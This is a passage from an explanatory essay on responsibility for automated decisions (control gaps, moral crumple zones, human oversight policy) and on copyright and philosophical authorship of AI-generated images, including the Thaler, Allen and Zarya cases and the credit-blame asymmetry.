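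Some responsibility gaps may also do little damage. Königs distinguishes being to blame from owing compensation, and a company that must pay for every injury its machines cause has a reason to make them safer even if nobody there did anything wrong. Danaher thinks some gaps are welcome, because certain choices are tragic whichever way they go. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients might reasonably prefer not to be the one who chose, though the patients' families might still want someone who can explain the choice.

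### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the real problem is a shortage of control. A machine has a "control gap" if its actual control over what happens falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine may lack this ability, but its makers can still build it to behave in many situations as if it had moral control.

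They measure the shortfall by risk. A drunk driver has a control gap because driving drunk exposes others to unacceptable danger. A sober, careful driver who hits someone because the sun was in their eyes does not have one, however bad the result. The acceptable level of risk can differ between people and machines, and we may forgive human failings we would not tolerate in a product.

A control gap can exist before anything goes wrong, and the duty to close it belongs to those who design, make or regulate the machine. If they neglect this duty and someone gets hurt, they are indirectly to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply this to organisations too. In their example, factory safety officers fail to put crucial protections in place, and a machine injures a worker. The machine's operators took part in what happened but have an excuse, because providing the protections was not their job.

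There are four ways to close a control gap:

- Make the machine a full moral agent, which nobody yet knows how to do.
- Give its operators meaningful human control, so that they can step in and correct it.
- Add safety barriers, such as hard limits on the financial risks that software lets a trader take.
- Restrict the circumstances in which it works, for instance by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

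These critics keep meaningful human control, but as one safety measure among several. They judge a system by whether it is safe enough, and a lift with good brakes can be safe enough with nobody in charge of each ride.

### The moral crumple zone

The operator of a badly designed system can be blamed for what it did despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because blaming the operator protects the system and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

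One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, and they stalled the aircraft. It was easier to blame them than to see the part played by a design under which they rarely flew by hand until something went wrong.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people assign blame this way. TU Delft's AiTech paper on meaningful human control, published in *AI and Ethics*, describes a study of crashes in partly automated cars in which participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash.

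Real cases are less clear-cut. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The test driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was careless by any ordinary standard and deserved some blame. But most people are bad at watching a machine that hardly ever needs them, and Uber chose to rely on someone doing so. Kozlovski points out that naming the safety driver as the responsible person would not by itself satisfy the tracing condition, which also requires suitable training and a real ability to act.

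Matthias feared that nobody would be blamed, but in a crumple zone the wrong person is blamed, which is a reason for caution about assigning responsibility without control. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a military robot does. Maximilian Kiener asks in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* whether people could take on responsibility just by declaring that they do. A general who freely makes such a declaration can hardly complain later, but a loan officer whose contract includes it has much less choice.

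The officer who signs 200 recommendations a day seems likely to become a crumple zone. If the 150th file contains a wrongful refusal, the bank can point to the officer's signature. The officer's best defence is a lack of control, since nobody could have checked the file properly in 2.4 minutes. The rule that people are to blame only for what they could control may be a poor test of whether a machine is safe, but it protects people who have little power over how they work.

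### Oversight as a cover for bad software

Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the policies fail because people mostly can't do the oversight required of them, and that the policies also make flawed software look acceptable. A court that uses a biased score to predict reoffending can answer criticism by saying that a judge makes the final decision. The company that sold the score and the officials who bought it then attract less scrutiny, and the judge takes the blame for errors he or she had little power to prevent.

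Green would reverse the burden of proof. A public body would first have to justify using an algorithm at all for a given kind of decision, then produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could review the justification and the evidence before the software came into use. Many countries regulate medicines in roughly this way, and don't let a company sell a drug on the promise that doctors will notice any harm it does.

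The argument depends on how badly people perform as overseers. If a reviewer catches even a third of a system's mistakes, dropping the review requirement would leave people worse off unless something better replaced it. Green's proposal is better, but it requires much more of governments than adding a reviewer does, and a government that finds it too demanding may do neither.

### The hiring manager who trusted the software

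Kevin Baum and colleagues (2022) invented a case in which a manager makes the final decision but does not seem responsible for what is wrong with it. Herbert, an executive in charge of hiring, uses software that recommends whom to reject. The software recommends rejecting April because it is biased against Black women. It gives no reasons, and Herbert has good reason to believe it has no such bias because it is accredited. He follows the recommendation.

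If Herbert had turned April down himself out of prejudice, he would be responsible in all three senses that philosophers distinguish. Kozlovski concludes that when Herbert uses the software, he is not directly responsible for the discrimination in any of these senses, and that the reason differs for each.

Herbert is not accountable, because it would be unfair to blame him. According to Baum and colleagues, people are responsible for an act only if they are in a position to know that they are doing it, under the relevant description. Herbert knew that he was rejecting April's application, but he had no way to know that he was discriminating against her.

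He is not answerable for the rejection either, because he can explain why he trusted the software but not why it ranked April as it did. He only passes on its result. The discrimination is also not attributable to him, because it expresses none of his values.

The three senses can apply separately if the facts change slightly. Suppose Herbert noticed that the software had not recommended a single Black woman all year, and carried on because looking into it would have been tedious. He would now be accountable, but he still could not explain why the software rejected April. The decision would express his laziness or indifference more than any hostility to Black women.

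When we look beyond Herbert, they also apply to different parties, and one may apply to nobody. If the accreditor skipped its tests, the accreditor is accountable. The company owes April an explanation even if nobody there was careless, because it chose to make decisions this way. And perhaps the discrimination expresses nobody's values, which Zeiser calls an attributability gap in *Owning Decisions* (2024). It isn't bad that nobody at the company is a racist, but April has still suffered discrimination.

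Baum and colleagues want such software to give reasons, as a human expert would. That would help most with answerability, provided the reasons were the real ones. If the software reported that April had scored poorly for "communication" and that score was biased, Herbert would know little more than before. Santoni de Sio, whose theory of control depends heavily on reasons, thinks explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

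Herbert had the authority to hire April, so in one sense he was in control throughout. His control did not help her, as critics of oversight rules would expect.

### What control is for

Defenders of human control can reply that critics have mostly attacked one reason for wanting it. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic distinguishes five purposes that control might serve and argues that each requires a different arrangement. If an organisation can assign responsibility without human control, that weakens the case for only some of these purposes.

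The purpose most obviously at risk is making sure someone is responsible. Davidovic accepts that an organisation might assign control almost arbitrarily for this purpose, as long as the assignment is clear. Strict liability, under which a system's owner must pay for the harm it does even if the owner is not at fault, would be enough for some legal purposes. Moral blame requires more, and Davidovic thinks the person responsible probably needs enough explanation to form a justified belief about the system, which Herbert lacked.

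Safety remains a purpose of human control, because having someone to blame doesn't make an unsafe machine safer. But Davidovic treats whether safety requires a person as an empirical question. On this view, people belong wherever they reduce mistakes, which might be at the final decision, at the choice of where to use the system, or nowhere. They may also need little explanation, since some users only have to know when not to trust the system. This fits well with the idea of control gaps.

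The critics' arguments about blame do not affect the argument from dignity. If it is wrong for a machine to kill someone without a person deciding that they should die, it remains wrong even when compensation and a conviction follow. Most accounts of dignity require a person to be the last link in the chain before the killing. Davidovic thinks similar reasons might apply to end-of-life decisions for patients, even where a machine would be just as accurate.

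Another purpose of control is to give the people affected a say. Someone refused parole because of a risk score may want to know enough about the score to challenge it, and here the control belongs more to the prisoner than to the official. Assigning responsibility to someone else does not meet this need. In the hiring case, this kind of control would let April contest her rejection, which probably matters more to her than Herbert's veto.

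Finally, an institution may want the appearance of control to keep the public's trust. A back-up driver might reassure pedestrians without making a car safer. Davidovic leaves open whether this is a good reason. Green's criticism applies fully here, because an appearance of control makes a flawed system look acceptable.

Considered separately, these purposes give the bank little reason to have one officer sign 200 recommendations a day. Such hurried checks do little for safety or the applicants, and it would be fairer to blame a head of credit. The officer's signature mainly serves to keep up appearances.

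The case of the illustrator who picks one of 120 generated images fits none of the five purposes very well, because the dispute is about credit rather than liability. A company can take on liability for a machine's mistakes by agreeing in advance to pay for them, but an illustrator cannot earn credit for drawing a dog by agreeing to accept it.

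## When copyright law counts the user of a generator as the author

Copyright lawyers need a test for when a person is the author of a picture that a machine produced, since claiming to be the author is not enough. American courts have looked for one since the 1880s, beginning with photographs. The usual test today is creative control, which makes a person the author of those parts of a work whose particular form they determined. An author in this legal sense has rights, chiefly the right to stop other people from copying.

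### Oscar Wilde and the camera

In 1882 Napoleon Sarony photographed Oscar Wilde in New York, and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company printed copies without permission. The company argued that a photograph is a mechanical record and has no author. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court sided with Sarony because he had posed Wilde, arranged the costume, draperies and light, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

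The Court did not hold that every photograph has an author. Later judges have protected photographs only so far as they reflect the photographer's decisions. In 2013, for example, a federal appeals court held that the copyright in a picture of a girl riding on her father's back did not cover the pose, their clothes or the church behind them.

Legal authorship can be partial. A photographer, for example, can be the author of only the framing and lighting of a picture, whereas a loan officer either decides an application or doesn't.

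### Can a machine be an author?

The first big American case about AI did not address creative control. In 2018 Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture and listed the "Creativity Machine", an AI system he had built, as its sole author. The US Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025 that an author must be human. The judges noted, among other things, that American copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and that some rights pass to the author's widow or children. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

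The judges did not decide that nobody can own a picture made with AI. Thaler eventually argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but he raised the point too late for them to consider it. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) explains that the court expressly left open how much a person must contribute when they use AI as a tool, which is the question in *Allen v. Perlmutter*.

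### Why 624 prompts were not enough

Jason Allen won first place in digital art at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. He entered prompts at least 624 times. BluPrint's *Lawsuit Copyright Refusal for AI-Generated Artwork* reports his estimate that this took more than 110 hours. He then touched up his favorite image in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Copyright Office offered to register his own changes if he gave up any claim to what Midjourney had generated. Allen refused, and he sued in September 2024.

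The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author of the result. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself, and the Office regards a prompt as mostly an idea. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes the Office's example, a picture of a cat in a robe that it generated from a prompt. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, or mention the human hand that appeared in the picture.

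Government lawyers applied this reasoning to Allen in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). They cited Midjourney's instructions, where the company told users that anything they left out of a prompt would be random, and that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. They also showed the court twelve pictures generated from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". Each showed a green owl-shaped jug, but the shapes, shades of green and eyes differed. The lawyers argued that because one prompt could produce such different jugs, whoever wrote it did not determine what any of them looks like.

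Allen has been compared to an art collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. American courts have rejected similar claims of authorship. A woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not its author, and neither was a builder who gave an architect a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. But a man who had a printer combine several maps could be the author of the result, because he gave exact directions and the printer only carried them out. On these precedents, a person can leave all the physical work to someone else and still be the author, as long as that work is mechanical.

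The number of prompts did not help Allen either. The Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that hard work does not entitle anyone to copyright. The Office went further and treated the 624 attempts as evidence against him, reasoning that someone who controlled the picture would not have needed so many. But repeated attempts don't by themselves show a lack of control, since a portrait painter may make dozens of sketches before finding the right pose. The better argument against Allen is that a painter can change the tilt of the head and keep everything else, while Allen, on the government's account, could only accept or reject a whole image.

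Allen would not disclose his prompts, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick. As a result, the government could describe what prompts generally do but could not compare his last prompt with the picture it produced.

The comparison with a commission may be right about what Allen did, but it also has a limit. Courts that rejected claims by collectors and builders were choosing between two people, such as a collector and a painter. Here they would be choosing between Allen and the public, because if he is not the author of the image, nobody is, and anyone may copy it.

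### What does count

The Copyright Office accepts several kinds of human contribution to a picture made with AI as authorship. If an artist feeds their own drawing into a generator, copyright covers the parts of the drawing that remain visible in the output. It also covers a person's changes to the output if they are creative enough, but routine sharpening or colour balancing doesn't qualify. A person can also own their selection and arrangement of generated material, much as an anthologist can own the arrangement of other people's poems.

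The U.S. Copyright Office first registered all of *Zarya of the Dawn*, an 18-page comic by Kris Kashtanova, then learned that Midjourney had made the pictures. In 2023 it cancelled the registration and issued a new one that covered the text and the arrangement of words and images on each page. The new registration excluded the individual pictures, although Kashtanova had entered hundreds or thousands of prompts.

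In January 2025 the Office registered an image called *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. It was made by Kent Keirsey, who runs Invoke, a company that sells image-generation software. Keirsey started with a generated picture and changed it about 35 times by inpainting, in which the user marks one region and has the software regenerate only that part. The Office refused at first, but registered the image after he supplied a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers how he selected, coordinated and arranged the generated pieces, but not the pieces themselves.

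The government says the Copyright Office has registered thousands of works made with AI. Applicants must identify what a person contributed and disclaim any AI-generated material that is more than trivial.

### Where Allen's case stands

Both sides have asked the federal court in Colorado to decide the case without a trial, and they finished their written arguments early in 2026. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as undecided in July, and no ruling seems to have followed by early December.

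The ruling may settle less than artists hope. Because Allen is challenging a government agency's decision, the judge will mainly ask whether the Copyright Office's refusal was reasonable on the evidence it had. The government argues that even if Allen wins, the court can only tell the Office to consider his application again. The judge could also rule against him solely because he refused to disclaim the generated material. The government says in a footnote that the case does not concern newer image models, released since early 2025, which let people revise a picture step by step in plain English.

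Ankit Sahni, who filed a similar lawsuit in California in May 2026, may have a better case. Sahni took a photograph of a sunset over a building and had an AI program render it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused registration because the program, not Sahni, determined where the new elements went and what colours they had. But the underlying photograph is his own, and according to IP & Media Law Updates, it may not be clear what the Office would ask him to disclaim. It might be the brushwork, since asking for Van Gogh's style does not involve choosing the individual strokes.

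### China, Britain and the European Union

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man surnamed Li, who had used prompts to generate a portrait of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, an open image model. A blogger had used the picture without his permission. The judges found that Li had made aesthetic choices when he wrote the prompts, set the parameters and adjusted both after seeing early results. They compared the software to a smartphone camera, which does more and more of the work while the photographer remains an author. They ordered the blogger to apologise and pay Li 500 yuan, about 70 dollars.

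Chinese courts have since asked for more proof. A court in Changshu protected a picture of a heart-shaped balloon whose maker had revised the prompts and then edited the result in Photoshop. A court in Zhangjiagang rejected the claim of a designer who could not reproduce her Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs and had no records of how she had adjusted them. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claimant who reconstructed the process afterwards instead of providing original records. People who write prompts can still get protection more easily in China than in the United States, but those who cannot show what they did may get none in either country.

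Under Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the legal author of a work that a computer generates without a human author is whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation. Protection lasts 50 years. That person need not have controlled the work's form, so the rule almost entirely avoids the American problem. But the user and the company that built the generator both made arrangements, so it is unclear which of them is the author. In 2006 a judge ruled that the programmer of a pool video game, not the player, was the author of the images that appear on screen during play. The ruling does not settle the question for generators, because someone who writes prompts has much more say over a picture than a player does. In December 2024 the government asked for views on abolishing the 1988 rule.

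EU law has no such rule for machine-made works. The EU Court of Justice asks whether a work reflects its author's "free and creative choices", which is in effect a test of creative control. In a 2011 case about a portrait photograph, it listed pose, lighting and framing as examples of such choices, much as the American judges had in 1884. In a 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Nicola Lucchi recommends keeping wholly machine-made output unprotected and adopting common criteria for works that people make with AI's help.

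### Must an author foresee the result?

A test of control that required artists to predict the result would exclude much of the art that copyright clearly protects. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where each drop of paint would land. A wildlife photographer who leaves a motion-triggered camera by a waterhole does not know which animal will come, or when.

The Copyright Office denies that it requires authors to predict the result. In its 2025 report, as Copyright Alliance explains, it said that what matters is how much control a person has, and that some randomness does not prevent someone from being an author. Jackson Pollock still chose the colours, the number of layers and the place of each addition, and moved his own body to make them. A photographer at a waterhole composes the frame by choosing the spot, lens, height and angle, even if a leopard then walks into it unexpectedly.

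A person can also predict a result without having controlled it. Most generators start from random noise, which they derive from a number called a seed. Someone who reuses the same seed and prompt with the same model can usually get the same picture again. But the Office does not think this is enough to make them the author, according to Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report* (2025). That seems right, because a person can know that a particular seed will produce a brown terrier facing left only after they have seen the picture.

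Accidents are harder to deal with. In a 1951 case about engravings of old paintings, an American court remarked that a copyist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the slip and copyright it. Allen relied on this to argue that he could adopt what Midjourney gave him. The government answered that the copyist at least made the slip himself. This distinguishes the two cases, but it relies heavily on whose hand moved, and the government had already agreed that an author need not do the physical work. National Law Review also objects that many artists do as Allen did and make small accidents on the page or canvas part of the work.

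The Office also seems inconsistent about tools. It treats software that removes an unwanted object from a photograph, or makes an actor look older, as mere assistance. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* points out that the Office does not explain why the person using such software has any more control than the user of a generator. When somebody deletes a lamp post from a photograph, the software generates the wall behind it. Perhaps the best defence is that the wall is a small part of a picture that a person otherwise made, but that defence depends on how much the machine contributed rather than on the kind of tool.

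### Whether choosing can amount to control

Some commenters on the Copyright Office's plans argued for "authorship by adoption", the view that picking one output from many shows enough judgement to make someone its author. The Office replied that a person who keeps revising a prompt is only "re-rolling" the dice. Even Allen conceded that someone who picks a shell off a beach may not own it as an author would.

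Some arithmetic shows how little a single choice can determine. Midjourney gave Allen four images for each prompt, so 624 prompts produced at least 2,496. Twelve yes-or-no questions are enough to single out any one of them, because twelve such questions can distinguish 4,096 things. A detailed picture contains far more than twelve decisions' worth of form, and something other than Allen's choice had to supply the rest. (His prompts supplied some of it, but the Office counts those as ideas.)

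Choices can shape an image more when they build on one another. Suppose an artist picks one of four images, has the generator make four variations of it, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Each pick is equivalent to answering two yes-or-no questions, so the artist has given 60 answers and followed one of about a billion billion possible paths. Dog breeders have changed the shape of whole breeds this way without designing any individual puppy. Keirsey's 35 rounds of inpainting also built on one another, and the Office registered the result. The government told the court that nothing in the record showed that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the last. But it also described him using a feature that makes new images similar to a chosen one, so some of his choices did carry over.

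Selection of this kind gives a person control in the ordinary sense, but American courts may still not accept it as authorship. In 2011 an appeals court refused copyright for a wildflower garden because its form came from nature, even though the artist had carefully chosen and planted the flowers. The government cites the case as if the same reasoning applied to generators, although a generator is not a force of nature.

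### Two proposals to replace the control test

Guan, in *Reconstructing Originality in Human–AI Collaboration under US Copyright Law* (2026), argues that the control test works for pictures made wholly by a person or wholly by a machine, but gives too little credit in between. Asking who controlled the details overlooks people who steer a process, reject dozens of variants and approve the final version. Guan would have examiners look for a person's contribution in four places:

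- Conception, meaning a specific plan, such as a storyboard, that shows in the finished work.
- Orchestration, or a documented procedure that shapes the result, for instance an outline that fixes a figure's pose.
- Curation, which is the selection and arrangement of material.
- Inscription, meaning substantial edits to the output.

In each case, the person's contribution must be visible in the work, and there must be some record of how it got there. John Cage composed music by tossing coins, and under this approach he could be the author because he made the rules and did the editing.

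Guan denies that this is the control test under another name. Guan is right about curation, which has never required control over the items selected, but less clearly right about orchestration, because a procedure counts only if it predictably leaves features that a person controlled. This makes prediction part of the test, though the Copyright Office says it does not need prediction. The proposal also changes fewer outcomes than Guan's criticism of the Office might suggest. Guan agrees that Allen's prompts alone were not enough, and thinks Allen should have documented and claimed his Photoshop work.

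In 2017, the legal scholar Shyamkrishna Balganesh argued instead that copyright law already depends on an unstated theory of who caused a work to exist, and that courts should openly treat causation as a separate requirement. Courts already ask a similar question when they decide who caused a harm. But Allen caused his picture in the sense that it would not exist without him, and the same may be true of the fair's organisers. For the test to be useful, courts would have to ask what caused the picture's particular form, which is very close to asking who controlled that form. Guan objects that the causation test does not specify which of a person's choices count or where in the work to look for them.

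In 2008 a federal appeals court held that when a cable company's customers recorded programmes on its remote machines, the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. So a person who presses a button can be the maker of a copy, and may be liable for it, yet a person who enters a prompt does not count as the maker of the picture. The two rulings are consistent, because authorship requires creativity and copying does not. But they leave the user of a generator in an awkward position, since the user may be liable if the output copies somebody else's work and has no rights in the output even if it copies nothing.

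### The illustrator's rights

The illustrator who writes 30 prompts, receives 120 images and publishes one unchanged is probably not that image's author under US law. Choosing one of 120 images contributes no more information than answering seven yes-or-no questions, and the rest of the picture came from the prompts and the generator. Guan's test would not help the illustrator either, because it gives no credit for leaving a single AI output to stand alone. Working differently could strengthen the illustrator's claim.

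| What the illustrator does | What American copyright would probably cover |
|---|---|
| Picks one of 120 images and leaves it unchanged | Nothing in the image |
| Writes one 600-word brief and uses the first result | Perhaps the brief, as a piece of writing, but not the image |
| Draws the dog by hand and has the generator finish it | Whatever parts of the drawing remain visible |
| Repaints the dog's head and moves the shadow | The repainting, if it goes beyond routine touching up |
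| Regenerates the picture region by region, with a record of each step | The selection and arrangement of the regions |
| Arranges twelve of the images in a picture book with a story | The story and the arrangement, but no single image |

The 600-word brief gives the illustrator a good deal of control by Wood's test, and it is the case where the law departs furthest from the view that control can be set in advance. *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) reports that the Copyright Office accepts that a very detailed prompt can contain the expressive elements a user wants, but still holds that the prompt does not control how the system turns them into a picture. A rival could therefore be free to copy the picture of the dog even if copyright barred them from reprinting the brief. The Office's conclusion depends on what generators could do in January 2025, and it would be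 hard to defend for a generator that reliably put every shadow where the brief specified.

In Beijing, the illustrator who picks one of 120 images would have a fair chance of being counted as the author if they had saved the 30 prompts and could explain why each differed from the one before. In Britain, they might have to show that they, rather than the company behind the generator, made the arrangements for creating the picture, but they would probably not need to show any control over it.

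## What makes a work someone's own

A court can decide who holds the copyright in a picture without deciding whose work it is. Under the British rule, the legal author might be the company behind the image generator. In the United States, a picture that took Jason Allen more than 110 hours may have no legal author. The illustrator who picked one of 120 generated images may still want to know whether it would be honest to say "I made this".

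Philosophers have at least four answers. The author may be the person who determines the form a work takes, the person who selects and endorses it, the person whose intention it carries out, or the person who answers for it. Someone who paints alone fills all four roles, so nobody has to choose between them. But when people make things for or through each other, as they did long before computers, different people fill these roles.

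### A patron, a plan, a speech and a film

In January 1503 Isabella d'Este, the marchioness of Mantua, commissioned Pietro Perugino to paint a battle between Love and Chastity. She specified in writing which goddesses to show, how to arm them and what each should be doing, and she sent a drawing. Perugino could leave out some minor figures but was not allowed to add anything of his own.

The American artist Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for wall drawings and usually had other people draw them. For *Wall Drawing 118*, from 1971, the drafters scatter fifty points over a wall at random and join every point to every other with a straight line. This produces 1,225 lines, which can all fall in different places from one wall to the next.

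In a speech in West Berlin in June 1987, President Ronald Reagan called on Mikhail Gorbachev to tear down the wall. A speechwriter, Peter Robinson, had written the line after his hostess at a dinner in the city said something similar. Diplomats tried to get it cut, but Reagan kept it.

A film director often works from someone else's script, and actors add ideas of their own. Until 2000, American directors could replace their name in the credits with "Alan Smithee" if they showed their guild that the studio had taken control of the film from them.

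| | Who determined its form? | Who selected and endorsed it? | Whose intention did it carry out? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella's painting | Perugino, within her limits | Isabella, by accepting it | Isabella's, and Perugino's in the details | Perugino for the painting, Isabella for the subject |
| *Wall Drawing 118* | LeWitt in outline, the drafters line by line | LeWitt, but only the plan | LeWitt's | LeWitt |
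| The Berlin speech | Mostly Robinson | Reagan | Reagan's, as far as Robinson could guess it | Reagan |
| A film | The director, with the writer, cast and crew | The director, or the studio if it has the final cut | Usually the director's | The director, unless the credit goes to Alan Smithee |

Most people would call Perugino, LeWitt and the director authors, and would hesitate over the speech.

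### Determining the form

The view that authors determine a work's form is the philosophical counterpart of creative control. It explains why people treat a work as evidence about its maker. If a painter put the shadow under a dog's jaw, we can ask why, and the answer may reveal something about how the painter sees dogs. A shadow supplied by a generator doesn't reveal how the illustrator sees them. The view also explains why directors who had largely shot a film disowned it, under the pseudonym Alan Smithee, once somebody else controlled the result.

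The obvious difficulty is LeWitt, who did not determine where any of the 1,225 lines would go. The best reply is that the exact position of a line is not part of the work, just as one singer's voice is not part of a song. LeWitt determined everything the drafters had to get right, and he could accept any wall that met those requirements. The illustrator can't easily use this reply, because anyone who looks through 120 images and keeps only one evidently thinks that the details the prompts left open mattered.

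The reply is also less convincing for some sculptures. *From Tools to Authors* (Arielli, 2024) describes how Maurizio Cattelan had Daniel Druet sculpt several of his best-known figures, including a kneeling Hitler. Druet sued for recognition as their author and lost. Arielli takes the ruling as a victory for the person with the idea, although the French judges rejected Druet's claim largely because he had sued a gallery and a museum instead of Cattelan. Visitors approaching the Hitler figure see what looks like a schoolboy at prayer, and then they see the face. Cattelan thought of the surprise, but it depends on the likeness Druet made, and it is hard to see why only one of them should count as an author.

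### Selecting and endorsing

In 1917 Marcel Duchamp submitted a urinal to an exhibition under the title *Fountain*. He determined nothing about its shape, so if it is his work, it is his because he chose it. The view that selection makes a work someone's own also fits Reagan, who kept a line his advisers wanted to remove. Arielli expects people who use highly capable generators to become more like art directors or curators, and we admire good curators.

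But a couple may choose a Shakespeare sonnet for their wedding because it expresses exactly what they feel, and nobody credits them with the sonnet even though they endorse every word. The difference from Duchamp seems to lie in what people admire. With *Fountain*, they admire his nerve in choosing a urinal, whereas the wedding guests admire the poem itself. Choosing a work makes someone the author only of the choice. The illustrator therefore deserves praise for spotting the one good image in 120, but not for the way the fur catches the light.

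Arielli compares language models to Cyrano de Bergerac, who in Edmond Rostand's play gives the tongue-tied Christian words to woo Roxane. Christian loves her and willingly signs the letters, but Roxane is still deceived, because she falls in love with whoever thought of them. A person's endorsement of a text also counts for less if the text has changed their mind, and experiments on writing with AI suggest this can happen.

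### Carrying out an intention

In *AI as artist*, Charles (2025) argues that authorship in the moral sense requires intentions and reasoning based on values. Current generators have neither, so in most cases the moral author is the person who uses them. Arielli's description of Renaissance workshops fits this view. Raphael left much of the painting to assistants, but people still attributed the results to him because the assistants were carrying out his plan.

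Isabella d'Este also had a plan, more detailed than most prompts, but the painting is a Perugino. Even she treated it as his. When it arrived in 1505, she told him that a more careful finish would have done him more honour. Someone could defend the role of intention by counting only intentions about form, since Isabella's concerned the subject and Perugino's the form. Intention would then add little to the view that authors determine the form.

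Charles's argument also doesn't show that the user is the author. If the generator has no intentions, it is not the author, but the picture might have no author at all, like a pattern of frost on a window. How much of the picture the illustrator intended depends on what the 30 prompts asked for.

Some literary critics would say that intentions matter less than all this suggests. Matějková and Ircing, in *The Author was Killed by an AI*, approach language models through Roland Barthes, who argued that an author's intentions should not limit what readers find in a text. On that view, people can get as much from reading a generated story as from any other, but they still have to decide who deserves credit for it and who is legally liable.

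### Answering for it

According to *Authorship and ChatGPT*, ChatGPT is not an author because it cannot assert or promise anything, has no beliefs or intentions, and cannot take responsibility for its texts. Academic publishers have relied on the last reason. In 2023 Springer Nature removed ChatGPT from one paper's author list because a language model cannot be accountable for an article.

The idea that an author is the person who answers for a work is old. Plato complained that writing cannot defend itself. *What is an author* (2025) revisits Michel Foucault's 1969 essay, which argued that texts began to have authors when somebody could be punished for them. This view is most convincing for political speech. A president who makes a promise is bound by it, and voters would rightly reject the excuse that a speechwriter chose the words.

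Answering for a text is neither sufficient nor necessary for being its author. A newspaper editor may have to answer for a libel that a reporter wrote, and an anonymous pamphleteer who never owns up is still the pamphlet's author. In the four old cases, the person who answers for the work is nearly always the one we would call its author, but that may be because we ask authors to answer for what they have made. Perugino, for example, had to hear Isabella's complaint because he had painted the picture.

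### Full blame and little credit

Suppose the illustrator's picture shows a real person in a humiliating pose, and the illustrator never checked for this. The illustrator is to blame, even though the picture took little skill to make. But if the same picture wins a prize, the lack of skill matters a great deal to how much credit the illustrator deserves.

The ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that language models make credit for a text harder to earn while leaving the standard for blame unchanged. They call this a credit–blame asymmetry, and one of them, John Danaher, quotes the core of the argument in *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2023). Credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice, whereas carelessness is enough for blame, even when nobody intended the harm. A language model reduces the effort and talent needed to produce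 a good text, but not the care that people owe before publishing it.

The argument seems right about someone who enters one prompt and publishes the result. It applies less clearly to someone who refines a picture over 30 rounds of choices, which can take effort and taste. The argument also compares different acts, since the blame is for publishing without checking and the credit would be for making the work. If people deserve blame for checking carelessly, they should also get some credit for checking carefully. Someone who finds the one false claim in a generated report has done something useful, though nobody would say they wrote the report.

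Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested the idea on 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who skims a blog post and puts it online. In some versions Robin had written the post by hand, using information from the internet. In others a standard language model had generated it, or a personalised model trained further on Robin's own earlier writing. The post then did either great good or great harm, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how much of the credit or blame Robin deserved. Compared with writing by hand, the average ratings changed by this many points:

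| | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

In Singapore, a programming error spoiled the comparison with handwriting. The drop in credit with a standard model was statistically significant in all three countries. Blame changed significantly only in Britain, where it rose. Participants gave Robin more blame than credit even when no AI was involved, and they rated the two on separate scales, so the evidence for the asymmetry is these changes, not the overall gap between blame and credit.

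Robin did no more work on the post with the personalised model than with the standard one, but in Britain and the United States regained most of the lost credit, apparently because participants counted the earlier writing. This resembles the way people trace a drunk driver's guilt back to the decision to drink. In China Robin regained less than half of the lost credit, and the difference between the two models was not significant. Earp and colleagues found no significant difference in credit between using the personalised model and writing by hand, but all three differences were in the same direction, so using a personalised model may still reduce the credit a person receives.

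### Whether one notion can carry both

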